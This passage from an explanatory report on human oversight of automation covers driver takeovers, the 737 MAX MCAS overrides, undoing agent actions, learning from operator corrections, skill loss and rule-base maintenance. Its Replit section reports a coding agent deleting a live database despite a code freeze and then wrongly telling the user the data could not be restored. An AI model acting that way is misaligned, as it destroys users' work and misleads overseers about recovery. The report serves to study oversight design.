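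| Driver | Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all conditions | 2.72 s | 91 m | Stops 17 m short |
| The same average, plus 1.33 s for a handheld device | 4.05 s | 135 m | Hits the vehicle at about 66 km/h |
| Model estimate for an urgent situation, hands free | 2.15 s | 72 m | Stops 36 m short |
| Model estimate for an urgent situation, handheld device | 2.71 s | 90 m | Stops 17 m short |

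The results differ because Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of a handheld device in more than one way. Experiments that compared drivers with and without the device found an average delay of 1.33 seconds. A statistical model of all 520 conditions gives a delay of 0.56 seconds in urgent situations. A driver with six seconds left is in an urgent situation, so the model's estimate probably fits this example better.

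But even the model's estimate is an average, and a driver with a phone who was a second slower than average would still hit the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues found that takeover times also vary more where the average is longer, and their averages leave out drivers who never responded. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against using the results to decide how much time is safe. One earlier review they describe considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and another considered 10 seconds adequate. Giving a driver 10 seconds at 120 km/h requires sensors that can detect the obstacle from 333 metres away.

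A fast takeover can be unsafe, because some drivers who respond quickly under pressure brake or steer dangerously hard. Drivers also use extra time when they have it. In one study with a 60-second countdown, they took over after an average of 19.8 seconds. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025) cites the finding that longer time budgets generally lead to slower takeovers but better performance.

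Better warnings and practice can help drivers take over somewhat sooner. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or vibration than to a purely visual warning, though few studies made this comparison. They were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over. Zhang and colleagues still recommend giving drivers more time, for instance with longer-range sensors, over inventing new kinds of warning.

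### The override on the Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX had an override that could stop a dangerous fault, but two crews still lost their aircraft to it. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, together killing 346 people. Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. Boeing intended MCAS to act when the wings met the oncoming air at too steep an angle. But the software relied on a single sensor to measure this angle, and the sensor gave a false reading on both flights.

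According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots could stop or reverse MCAS with switches on the control wheel that moved the stabilizer electrically. But if the false reading continued, MCAS lowered the nose again five seconds after they released the switches. To keep it off, they had to use two cutout switches on the control stand, which disconnected the stabilizer's motor from both MCAS and the switches on the wheel.

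On the Lion Air flight, MCAS lowered the nose more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but the last few corrections were incomplete, and the aircraft crashed into the sea. A different crew had met the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The captain disconnected the stabilizer motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, and saw the problem return almost immediately. He disconnected it again, and the crew adjusted the stabilizer by hand for the rest of the flight. The override could therefore work, but this crew had help diagnosing the fault. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* states that a third pilot travelling in the cockpit had recognized what was happening.

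The Ethiopian crew used the cutout switches after MCAS had acted twice. This stopped MCAS, but the stabilizer was still out of position, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The cutout had also disconnected the electric switches that could have moved the stabilizer back, and the crew could not reconnect them without reconnecting MCAS. About 32 seconds before the crash, the flight recorder registered two brief electric adjustments, which suggests that somebody had reconnected the motor. Five seconds later, MCAS lowered the nose again.

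Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognize an unintended movement of the stabilizer and correct it immediately. Its simulator tests moved the stabilizer as MCAS would but did not simulate a failed sensor. On the real flights, the false sensor reading also triggered a stall warning, which shook the captain's control column, and alerts about airspeed and altitude. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several warnings at once would affect the pilots' response.

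Boeing expected pilots to respond in about four seconds, according to AirlineGeeks' *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*. But Fortune (2020) reports that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in 2012. The first nose-down movement lasted about ten seconds on the Lion Air flight and nine on the Ethiopian one. Responding in four seconds would have interrupted the movement before it was half complete, but after ten seconds a pilot would have had to reverse all of it.

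The NTSB's report shows that Boeing's safety assessment depended on a pilot response that Boeing had not tested under realistic conditions. The report did not analyze what the pilots did, as NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt pointed out. It therefore cannot show whether other crews would have saved the aircraft.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, later required that safe flight not depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure. The FAA (2020) reports that MCAS now uses two sensors and acts only once each time the angle becomes too steep. It also stops moving the stabilizer while the pilots can still control the nose. A separate monitor detects and stops false commands from the flight computers. The FAA had approved the original design, so it was partly reviewing its own work, but the changes closely match what the flight recorders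 showed. They also reduce the need for a fast takeover, which is safer than asking pilots to react faster.

### Undoing what an agent has done

Users often cannot take over from an AI agent in time. A user who needs three seconds to press "Stop" cannot prevent an agent from deleting a folder in a tenth of a second. Stopping an agent can also fail, because a command it started may keep running in the background or a scheduled task may start the agent again an hour later. If a user interrupts an agent while it is moving 1,000 files, some may be in the old folder and others in the new one. The ability to undo an agent's work is therefore especially important.

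A checkpoint is a saved copy of a system's state that the operator can restore. It works best when the system keeps everything that matters in one place, such as a folder of program files. When Anthropic added checkpoints to its coding agent Claude Code in September 2025, the checkpoints covered the agent's edits to files but not changes it made by running commands. A user who restored a checkpoint could therefore get back an earlier version of the program but still have a database that the agent's commands had changed.

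Restoring a checkpoint also removes any good work done since. Suppose an agent enters wrong prices for 40 products at 10:00, and the operator notices at noon, after the shop has taken 300 orders. Restoring the 9:55 checkpoint would correct the prices but delete the 300 orders. If the system logs each change, the operator can instead restore only the 40 prices. The operator would still have to contact customers who paid the wrong amount.

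A compensating action offsets an earlier action without restoring the earlier state. A refund compensates for a payment, and a cancellation for a booking, but the customer may lose a fee or find that the original offer has expired. When a task has several steps, the system should usually compensate for them in reverse order. For example, if an agent books a flight and then an airport transfer, it should cancel the transfer first. Otherwise a failure halfway through could leave the customer with a transfer but no flight.

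Some actions have no adequate compensation. An agent that sends a password to a stranger can change the password, but it cannot make the stranger forget what they have already read with it, and a satellite cannot recover fuel it has burned. Whether someone can undo an action may also depend on when they try. A program can cancel an email that is still in the outbox but not one the recipient has read, so holding messages for a minute gives the user a chance to change their mind.

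Designers can therefore let an agent take easily reversible actions on its own and require approval for the rest. They can also put the irreversible step last. An agent planning a trip could find a hotel with free cancellation and check the dates with the user before it buys a non-refundable flight. Both approaches require someone to identify correctly which actions can be undone, which is difficult when the same command can delete either a temporary file or the only copy of a photograph.

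An agent's success rate does not show how much it relies on correcting its own errors. Suppose two agents each complete 80 of 100 tasks. One makes an error in 20 tasks and never recovers. The other makes an error in 60 but recovers in 40 of them, a recovery rate of 67%. The agents may be equally useful for editing a document with a saved history, but if the tasks were irreversible payments, the second could send 60 wrong payments instead of 20. Developers should therefore report error and recovery rates as well as success rates.

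### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building with it. The database contained records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, instructing the agent not to make any changes, but the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database.

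By Lemkin's account, the agent then told him that he could not restore the data. He tried anyway, and it worked, but he might not have tried if he had believed the agent. An agent's statement about whether an action can be undone is weak evidence, for the same reasons as its other explanations of its behavior. The operator needs a list of restore points from the storage system and a control for restoring from them that works without the agent. The agent should also not have permission to delete the backups.

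Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. It would also work on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change the program. Separating the databases keeps the agent from repeating the mistake during development, but it does not explain why the agent ignored the freeze, and the agent might ignore a different instruction in another task.

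### Correcting the cause as well as the outcome

On the flight before the Lion Air crash, the crew of the same 737 MAX countered its repeated nose-down movements and landed safely, but the cause was not fixed. The captain told an engineer about the airspeed and altitude alerts and a warning light. The NTSB's account of what he reported does not mention the nose-down movements. The sensor still gave a false reading on the next flight, which crashed, killing everyone on board.

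A failure can also have several causes, and what a repair protects depends on which cause it corrects. An earlier repair had left the sensor miscalibrated. Replacing the sensor would have protected that aircraft. The FAA reports that the sensor's repair manual now requires an independent final check, which should prevent similar mistakes. But sensors can fail in other ways, so only the change to MCAS protected the whole fleet from a false reading by one sensor. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had first ordered pilots to use the cutout switches if this fault occurred and to leave them in the cutout position. Four months later, the crew of the Ethiopian flight used those switches, but the aircraft still crashed.

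Satellite controllers face the same problem with automation that runs on every pass. If a program stops at night and an operator completes the pass by hand, the program will stop again the next time the same conditions occur. Mitchell wanted an on-call operator to handle each new situation only once, then update the automation's knowledge so that it could handle the situation itself. She argued that operators should be able to make this repair without a software engineer.

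Operators can do this only if the program represents its knowledge in terms they use in their own work. Suppose an operator notices that a program resends commands needlessly at the start of each contact, when the satellite's count of received commands is out of date. The operator would describe the repair as waiting until the satellite has updated its count. If the rule for resending is written in program code, the operator has to explain the problem to an engineer while the program keeps resending commands. The engineer may not know why the count is late and may write a condition that fails in some other case.

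Mitchell's group designed editing tools for this purpose in its Apprentice program. An operator may misdiagnose the cause of a failure, and a repair can cause a new fault elsewhere, so Mitchell's claim that such automation "will never fail the same way twice" is too strong. In the AutoPass evaluation, controllers only suggested repairs, so the results do not show whether they could have made the repairs correctly themselves.

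### When the fault is in a neural network

To repair a language model, operators and developers can change the system around it or retrain it. They cannot edit a rule, because the model's behavior depends on billions of numbers called weights. No single weight contains the decision to delete a database, and changing the weights involved could alter how the model handles many other tasks.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who can usually apply it | Main weakness |
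|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The text the model reads before it acts | The operator, in ordinary language | The model may not follow them |
| Rules in the surrounding software | Which of the model's proposed actions go ahead | An administrator or programmer | The rules may miss another way of doing the same thing |
| Restricted permissions | The data and tools the agent can use | An administrator, or sometimes the operator | They also block legitimate work that needs the same access |
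| Retraining | The weights themselves | The model's developer | It is slow and can change other behavior |

Prompts are closest to what Mitchell wanted, because operators can write and revise them in their own terms. But unlike a condition in AutoPass, which determined what the program did, a prompt only influences a model. The agent deleted the database even though Lemkin's instruction to freeze changes was easy to understand. An operator who adds a sentence to the prompt after a mistake should test it several times before relying on it.

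A rule in the surrounding software can block an action, such as deleting a whole database table, whatever the model writes. But if the rule only rejects the delete command, the agent could still empty the table one row at a time or run a script that contains the command. Giving the agent read-only access to the live database prevents all of these. The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer is similar, because it leaves the pilots in control even if MCAS activates wrongly.

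Permissions cannot prevent every harmful action, because an agent needs some access to be useful. An agent that answers customers' emails must be able to send messages, and the same permission lets it send a helpful answer or a false promise. The operator can review messages before the agent sends them, while the developer tries to correct the model's behavior through retraining. The developer needs examples of what went wrong and what the agent should have done instead, so the operator's records of failures are useful even when the operator cannot make the repair.

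Restricting access may also hide a fault in the model. If an agent with read-only access tries to delete a table, the database blocks the command and no data is lost, but the attempt shows that the model still misunderstands its task. The operator should see that attempt in the log. Otherwise, someone may later give the agent wider access because it has gone months without causing damage.

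## Learnability: systems that learn from corrections and people who learn the system

An override shows what the operator thinks the system should have done. If nobody records it, another operator may have to make the same correction on the next shift. Learnability in the Georgia Tech sense, where the system learns from overrides, is meant to prevent this. It can conflict with learnability in the usability sense, where people learn the system, because operators get less practice as the system needs fewer corrections.

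### How Apprentice learns

Mitchell's group designed Apprentice to collect knowledge from controllers as they worked. Thurman and colleagues describe it as a "cognitive apprentice" that accumulates knowledge as the operations staff refine and extend it. Mitchell divides the process into three phases.

In the first, developers build an operator function model, which the group uses to represent operators' activities as a network. Experienced controllers then check the model's predictions against what they would do themselves.

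In the second phase, Apprentice runs silently while controllers test the ground system before launch and operate the satellite in early orbit. It predicts their actions and stores each situation where they act differently. After the pass, the controllers replay these situations, work out why the prediction was wrong, and correct the model with graphical editors.

The third phase begins when the model covers the situations that typically arise. Apprentice then controls passes with nobody present, and an on-call operator resolves any new problem and adds the solution to the model.

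The silent phase lets operators find some faults before those faults cause harm. If the model predicted that controllers would resend a command too early in a contact, Apprentice would record the difference between the prediction and what the controllers did, but send nothing. Apprentice would miss a fault that produced the right action for the wrong reason, because the prediction would match the controllers' action.

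A person decides what each mismatch means, so Apprentice does less of the learning itself than its name suggests. The replay gives somebody a chance to notice a controller's mistake before it becomes a rule, and other controllers can read the resulting edit. But the review takes time after every pass with a mismatch, and it requires controllers experienced enough to judge who was right.

Mitchell's group planned to use NASA's TRACE satellite to test whether operators could understand and repair the mismatches in Apprentice, and whether the repaired model could then control routine passes. The evaluation would include only problems that a newly certified controller should handle easily, so even a good result would have been little evidence of how the model would perform on difficult passes.

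Mitchell's report ended in August 1999, before the evaluation. A year later, Mitchell and colleagues still described Apprentice as "in progress". Thurman was writing his doctoral thesis on it, but searches found neither the thesis nor any result from TRACE.

### Why corrections during operation are worth more

Another limitation of Apprentice's silent phase is that, while people are in control, the program gets examples only from situations that competent people get into. Once it acts on its own, its mistakes will lead it into other situations, and it may have no examples of how to recover from them.

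*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes this problem for programs that learn by copying an expert. Suppose a task has *T* steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and the program's action differs from the expert's with probability *ε* in situations the expert encounters. When the program runs alone, its expected total penalty can exceed the expert's by as much as *T*²*ε*. *T* is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the *T* steps and may raise the penalty at every later step.

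This is an upper limit, but some tasks do behave this way. Imagine a program that has to keep a switch in its original position by copying the previous setting at each step. In the expert's recordings the previous setting is always right, and the program copies it wrongly 1% of the time. When it runs alone, it copies its own last output. After one slip it therefore stays wrong until a second slip happens to reverse the first. The chance of being wrong at step *t* is (1 − (1 − 2*ε*)^*t*)/2. Adding this up over *T* steps gives a formula that Ross and colleagues quote for the expected number of mistakes:

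*T*/2 + 1/2 − (1 − (1 − 2*ε*)^(*T*+1)) / 4*ε*

The table compares this program with one that errs on 1% of the steps it actually meets, including those that follow its own mistakes.

| Steps in the task | Expected mistakes when each slip carries forward | Expected mistakes at 1% of all steps |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 9.4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 28.7 | 1.0 |

Both programs have an error rate of 1%, but a test on the expert's recordings measures the first program only in situations where everything has gone well so far.

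The DAgger algorithm (short for Dataset Aggregation) trains a program on the situations its own actions lead to. An expert first demonstrates the task, and the program learns from the demonstration. Then the program runs, and the expert gives the action they would have taken in each situation it reached. The program retrains on all the examples collected so far, and the process repeats. Over several rounds, the examples come to include situations caused by the program's mistakes, along with the actions the expert would take to recover.

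Under certain technical conditions and with enough examples, DAgger finds a program whose expected cost exceeds the expert's by at most *uTε*, plus a constant that does not grow with the task length *T*. Here *ε* is the program's error rate in the situations it reaches itself, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the expert can recover within a few steps, *u* is small, and the extra cost grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*².

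If one action can ruin the whole task, *u* may be as large as *T*, and the guarantee is no better than the one for learning from recorded demonstrations. Learning during operation therefore helps most where operators can recover from mistakes. For irreversible actions, such as burning a satellite's fuel, the program should learn in a simulator. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a car-racing game and *Super Mario Bros.*, where mistakes do no harm, and report that it outperformed earlier methods.

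The linear guarantee also depends on keeping *ε* low in a wider range of situations. Situations that follow a mistake can be more varied than those in the recordings, and a simple program may be unable to copy the expert well in all of them.

DAgger requires an expert to label every situation the program reaches, whereas an operator who overrides a system corrects only the mistakes they notice. DAgger's formal guarantee therefore does not extend to a system that learns from overrides alone. It also does not strictly apply to Apprentice, whose model people edit by hand, but the reasoning behind it explains how Apprentice could match controllers' actions throughout its silent phase and still fail when it ran unattended. The corrections that on-call operators made in the third phase would have covered some of the situations missing from the second.

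### Corrections that include a reason

When a user overrides an action, the system can learn that the action was wrong but not why. Suppose an email program puts a message from Bob about hockey in the project folder, and Alice moves it to the sports folder. The program might learn that messages about hockey belong there, or that messages from Bob do.

In *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015) tested a way for users to directly correct the reasons behind a system's predictions. Their prototype, EluciDebug, sorted messages into two folders, hockey and baseball, and showed which words and folder sizes had led to each prediction. Users could move a message to the right folder. They could also add or remove words and drag a bar to change how strongly a word counted towards either topic.

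EluciDebug used a naive Bayes classifier, which multiplies the evidence from each word. Suppose the folders are the same size, "Stanley" is three times as likely to appear in a hockey message as in a baseball message, and "pitch" is four times as likely to appear in a baseball message. If a message contains each word once and its other words are neutral, the odds are 4 to 3 in favor of baseball, a 57% probability. A user who knows that "Stanley" refers to hockey's Stanley Cup can raise the word's ratio from three to eight. The odds become 8 to 4 in favor of hockey, a 67% probability, and the change also affects later messages containing the word.

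A user's adjustment would normally lose influence as the classifier learned from more messages. Kulesza and colleagues recalculated the adjustment so that it kept the same weight relative to the new data. They cite research on learning thermostats showing that people stop giving feedback to a system that appears to ignore it.

The experiment had 77 participants with little or no programming experience. Forty used the full version, and 37 used one that showed no explanations and let them correct only a message's folder. The classifier began with ten labeled messages, and participants had 30 minutes to improve it. Kulesza and colleagues measured its performance with the F1 score, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 when neither occurs.

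| Measure | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of messages labeled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 score with the classifier's selected words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 score when the classifier used every word in the labeled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Average improvement in F1 per user action, with the selected words | 0.34% | 0.16% |
| Score on a test of how the classifier worked, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

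The full version did better on the first two F1 scores, but the group without explanations did better when the classifier used every word. That group had labeled almost four times as many messages, and the extra words let the classifier make use of those labels. Many simple corrections may therefore be better than a few explained ones where labeling is quick and examples are plentiful. Operators of a system that mostly works are in the opposite position, because they have few mistakes to correct. When the groups were compared after the same number of actions, the one without explanations was never ahead, whichever words the classifier used.

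The understanding scores are less convincing than they look because participants who had used the full version could see a list of the classifier's important words during the test, like the one in the prototype, while the others could not. Most of the difference came from questions about words with no obvious connection to the topic, where such a list would help most. The explanations had also told the full-version participants that folder size affected the predictions, yet they averaged only 1.8 points out of 8 on that part of the test.

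Kulesza and colleagues chose naive Bayes partly because they could explain it accurately without overwhelming people, and they left open whether the approach would suit other models. A language model's behavior isn't determined by a short list of words, so users can't correct it by dragging a bar to change a word's weight.

### Corrections that AI agents store

AI agents often store corrections as text that the language model reads before later tasks. Since early 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code has been able to write notes based on a user's corrections and preferences. It loads these notes at the start of later sessions, and users can edit or delete them as text files.

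This resembles Apprentice in that people can read and repair what the system has learned themselves. But the agent decides what to write down, and it may generalize badly. A user who says "don't change the tests" while fixing one fault may later find that the agent has written a note never to change tests in that project. The agent may also ignore the note, as it may ignore any other instruction in a prompt.

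Stored mistakes can also spread. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that when a new task resembled one in an agent's memory, the agent tended to produce a similar output. If the stored output was wrong, the agent carried the error over to the new task and could store it again.

Condensing the notes can also make a system less accurate. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang et al., 2025) describes a model that repeatedly rewrote its own collected lessons. In one step it cut its notes from more than 18,000 tokens to 122, and its accuracy fell from 66.7% to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored without any notes. The paper proposes adding and revising lessons individually instead of rewriting the whole collection. A user could also review one changed lesson more easily than a rewritten collection.

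Both studies dealt mainly with lessons that agents drew from their own attempts at tasks, not with corrections from people supervising real work. They show how a store of experience can go wrong, but they do not show how often an operator's override prevents the next mistake.

### When learning from overrides makes a system worse

Operators sometimes override a system when it is right. Kulesza and colleagues acknowledge that user feedback can make a classifier's predictions worse, and they gave EluciDebug an undo button with no step limit.

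The danger grows as the system improves. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions and 50 are wrong. The operator overrides 30 of the wrong actions and mistakenly overrides 10 of the 950 right ones. A quarter of the overrides are therefore wrong, even though the operator left about 99% of the right actions alone.

Now suppose the system improves until only 10 actions in 1,000 are wrong, and the operator is as careful as before. The operator will override six of the wrong actions and again about 10 of the right ones. More than half the overrides are now mistakes, and a system that learned from all of them could lose some of its improvement.

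An operator's silence is also misleading. In the first case, the operator let 960 actions pass without comment, and 20 of them were wrong. A system that treated silence as approval would learn to repeat those 20 mistakes, which are probably the hardest to notice. The operator may not have been looking at all. Billings and Bainbridge warned that people watch reliable automation less closely, so silence becomes weaker evidence that an action was correct as the system becomes more reliable. A system should therefore record whether the operator examined each action, and treat unexamined actions as unknown.

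A correct override may also not apply to later cases. A controller might skip a step because of a storm at the ground station, but the step would be correct again the next day. Other overrides reflect personal preference. If two controllers prefer different procedures, a system that learns from each in turn will keep changing its behavior, and neither controller will know what to expect.

EluciDebug reduced this problem for a single user by highlighting predictions that had changed after the user's last action and showing whether its confidence had risen or fallen. On a shared system, designers can hold proposed lessons until somebody reviews them, then introduce them together at an announced time. Maintainability covers whether users' existing habits will still work with the new version.

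Some systems perhaps should not learn in use. If an airliner adapted to its usual crew, it would behave differently from the one the next crew had trained on, and no test before delivery could cover every version. The manufacturer can instead collect overrides from the whole fleet, look for a common cause and change every aircraft at once. This takes longer, and pilots must repeat the correction in the meantime. The case for learning in use is stronger in a satellite control room, where one team runs the same automation on every pass and can review each lesson.

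### Teaching people to use the system

The international usability standard ISO 9241-110 uses learnability in the sense of people learning the system. Under its 2020 edition, a system should help people discover what it can do and how to use it, let them explore, minimize what they have to learn, and support them when they need to learn something.

People can explore a system safely only if their mistakes have no lasting effects. A new user can try every menu in a drawing program and undo the results, but an agent with access to a company's email could send real messages while someone is trying it out. Its designers would have to provide a practice account or a mode that shows messages without sending them.

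Minimizing what people have to learn can also leave them less prepared to supervise. A program with a single "Start" button is easy to use, but its operator may learn nothing about the work the program does and will need that knowledge when it stops halfway.

GT-VITA, a tutoring program from Mitchell's group, used the same operator function model as the group's other programs and taught three kinds of knowledge. Trainees learned what each part of the ground system was and did, and then the procedures for using it. They also learned operational skill, which meant combining this knowledge to manage several tasks at once while the system kept changing. They practiced on a realistic simulator with an almost complete copy of the controllers' interface.

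The group planned a tutor that would gradually turn into an assistant. A trainee would learn with GT-VITA and later work with GT-MOCA, the assistant that shows operators their expected activities. Because both programs used the same model of the work, the trainee would not have to learn a new description of it. *Intelligent tutoring and aiding in satellite ground control* presents this design as suited to technically minded adults in complex fields, and GT-VITA as a first attempt at the tutoring half.

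Mitchell reports that GT-VITA taught a wide range of knowledge effectively. The "novices" who tested it were managers and software developers at NASA's Goddard center and new members of flight operations teams. She gives no scores and mentions no comparison group, and the managers and developers may already have known a good deal about satellite control, so it is unclear how much GT-VITA helped new controllers.

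A comparison group matters here because people trained with ITSSO, the research group's earlier tutor, performed no better than people who had explored the simulator without tutoring. Much of what GT-VITA's trainees learned may likewise have come from using its simulator. NASA made GT-VITA the foundation of required training for all its satellite ground controllers and was still using a version in 1999. This is good evidence that the program was practical, but it does not show that trainees learned more with the tutor than they would have with the simulator alone.

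### Skills that fade

Operators learn skills in training but need practice to keep them. If Apprentice had worked as planned, an on-call operator would have handled each new situation once and then left it to the program. Over time, the operator would have had little practice except on problems that nobody had solved before.

*Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) reviews 52 papers from the journal *Human Factors* on how people and automation interact. Vu and colleagues conclude that successful automation can lead people to rely on it and lose their knowledge of the process through inactivity, which makes it harder for them to respond when the automation fails. Much of this research concerns emergencies in physical systems, such as aircraft and power plants, and they question how far it applies to office work.

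Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centers in Poland that had introduced an AI system for detecting polyps at the end of 2021. They looked only at examinations done without the AI, and compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

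The rate at which doctors found adenomas without the AI fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, or about 60 fewer patients in every 1,000. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so beginners' mistakes cannot explain the fall.

The study was observational, however, and something else may have changed between the two periods. Examinations with the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than the doctors' rate before they began using the AI. Since such systems usually raise detection, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences such as patients' age and sex and still found a decline, but they could not adjust for differences they had not measured. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill acquired over thousands of examinations. The doctors may instead have been less attentive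 without the AI's prompts, which might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

### Skills that never form

People who learn their work with automation may never acquire the skills that their predecessors are losing. Bainbridge predicted this for process plants in 1983. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested it in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomized trial at Anthropic with 52 programmers. All of them knew Python but had not used Trio, a Python library for running several tasks at once. They all completed two exercises with Trio, but only half could use an AI assistant. All of them then took a quiz without it.

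The group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the group without it. The largest difference was in questions about debugging, the skill a programmer needs most when checking code that an AI has written. The group without AI ran into more errors during the exercises and probably learned from having to resolve them. The group with the assistant finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference that was not statistically significant.

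Shen and Tamkin assigned programmers to the groups at random, so differences between the programmers are a less likely explanation than in the Polish study. But they measured learning only once, immediately after a short exercise with one unfamiliar library. The programmers who used the assistant might have caught up or fallen further behind over weeks of work. That assistant was a chat assistant that answered questions. The trial did not test an agent that writes and tests the whole program, which would leave its user even less to practice.

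Losing a skill matters only if somebody still needs it. Few drivers can adjust an engine by hand, and that doesn't make cars less safe. If an AI system for colonoscopy were always available and reliably better than a doctor, the doctor's unaided detection rate would matter less. This argument is weaker for operators, who have to recognize when the automation is wrong and continue without it when it fails. They need the skills that checking and taking over depend on, though they may not need every skill the automation replaced. For example, a programmer who supervises an agent still needs to be able to tell whether a test checks the right thing, even after forgetting how to type a particular command.

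Regular practice without the automation is the obvious remedy, but it can cause harm. If the AI helps doctors find adenomas, a doctor who practices on patients without it will miss some that it would have caught. Practicing on recorded examinations would avoid this harm, just as simulators let pilots and satellite controllers practice safely.

How people use an assistant may also matter. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, programmers who asked the assistant conceptual questions or had it explain its code tended to score much higher than those who handed over the whole task. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked questions may already have been keener to learn. Researchers could test whether the questions themselves help by randomly assigning some programmers an assistant that asks for their diagnosis before offering its own.

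## Maintainability: keeping the system correct as its world changes

Operators can lose skills they do not use, and a program can become wrong even if nobody changes it. NASA's Earth Observing-1 (EO-1) satellite, launched in 2000 with a design life of 18 months, was still working more than seven years later. *Strategies and Techniques for Automation as Implemented in EO-1 Flight Operations* (DeHart and Sahin, 2008) reports that by then a fault had cut off the engineering data the satellite recorded between contacts. Any program that relied on those data would have needed a change.

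Maintaining a program often means extending it as well as correcting it, because new equipment can bring tasks the old program never did. Who can respond to a change depends on what changed.

| What changes | Example | Who can usually respond |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A data link on a satellite fails | Operators, if they can edit the program's settings; otherwise a programmer |
| Procedures | A mission adds a check before sending commands | Operators know the new procedure, but a programmer may have to enter it |
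| Staff | The person who wrote the rules leaves | Managers and colleagues, through training and records |
| Data | Customers start using a new form | Operators may notice the errors, but a developer may have to retrain the system |
| The underlying model | A provider replaces the language model behind an agent | The provider makes the change; the operator can test the new version and sometimes keep the old one |

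ISO/IEC 25010, an international standard for software quality, divides maintainability into several parts, three of which correspond to the stages of a repair. Analysability is how easily people can find the cause of a fault and judge what a change would affect. Modifiability is how easily they can make the change without introducing new defects, and testability is how easily they can check the result. A system can be strong in one and weak in another. For example, people can edit an AI agent's prompt in seconds but may struggle to foresee what else the new wording will affect.

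### XCON, a rule base that kept changing

Customers of the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) could choose from many kinds of components, and some orders combined incompatible parts or left out essential ones. XCON, an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from human specialists), checked and completed customers' orders and worked out where each component should go in the cabinets. John McDermott and his associates at Carnegie Mellon University developed it, and DEC received it in 1980 with about 750 rules.

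DEC had to maintain the program it had received. Polit's *R1 And Beyond* describes how the company formed a maintenance group, mostly of engineers who were not AI experts. None of them knew the programming language McDermott's team had used to write the rules. They needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could take over.

XCON had grown to about 1,000 rules by then, and later reached 2,500. Polit, who worked at DEC, thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. When DEC acquired a related program for its sales staff, XCON's maintainers had no time to look after that program, so the company had to train more people. It eventually set up a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

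The rules also went out of date quickly. *A Knowledge-Based Configurator that Supports Sales, Engineering, and Manufacturing* (Wright, Weixelbaum et al., 1993) reports that DEC estimated 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed every year, and by some estimates the program had 6,000 rules. If the changes were spread evenly, maintainers would have had to revise 2,400 to 3,000 rules a year, or about ten to twelve every working day. They could not choose when to make these revisions, because the program had to handle each new product as soon as customers could order it.

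A new rule can also interfere with old ones. Suppose one rule puts a disk drive in the first free slot, and a maintainer adds another for a power supply that needs two adjacent slots. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but if the program places the drive first, the drive may take one of the only two adjacent slots that are free. To foresee this, the maintainer has to know about a rule that someone else may have written years earlier. DEC divided the rules into modules so that maintainers could specialize, and developed a new rule language to make XCON's successor easier to change.

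Wright and colleagues took a different approach in PROSE, which configures telephone equipment for AT&T. Some of AT&T's products changed almost as fast as DEC's, so PROSE faced a similar problem. It keeps descriptions of the products separate from most of the software that uses them. One description might specify that two kinds of circuit pack share seven slots, so an order with two packs of one kind can have at most five of the other. The software checks new descriptions for contradictions, and product experts can read them with a little help. This makes the knowledge easier to analyze and modify. These favorable claims come from the people who built PROSE.

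XCON was still worth maintaining. It configured the orders for every VAX-11 computer that DEC made in the United States.

### Keeping experience when staff leave

DEC's main difficulty was that its products changed. At the SAMPEX control center the staff changed too, and GT-FIXIT, the Georgia Tech program that retrieves similar past faults, was meant to keep controllers' experience available after they left.

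The program groups its stored cases into more general classes, so a controller can recognize the type of fault even if no earlier case matches exactly. Mitchell's group used a model of the controllers' work to decide how to index the cases. Adding a case should also be less risky than adding a rule to XCON, because a stored case does nothing until a controller decides it applies.

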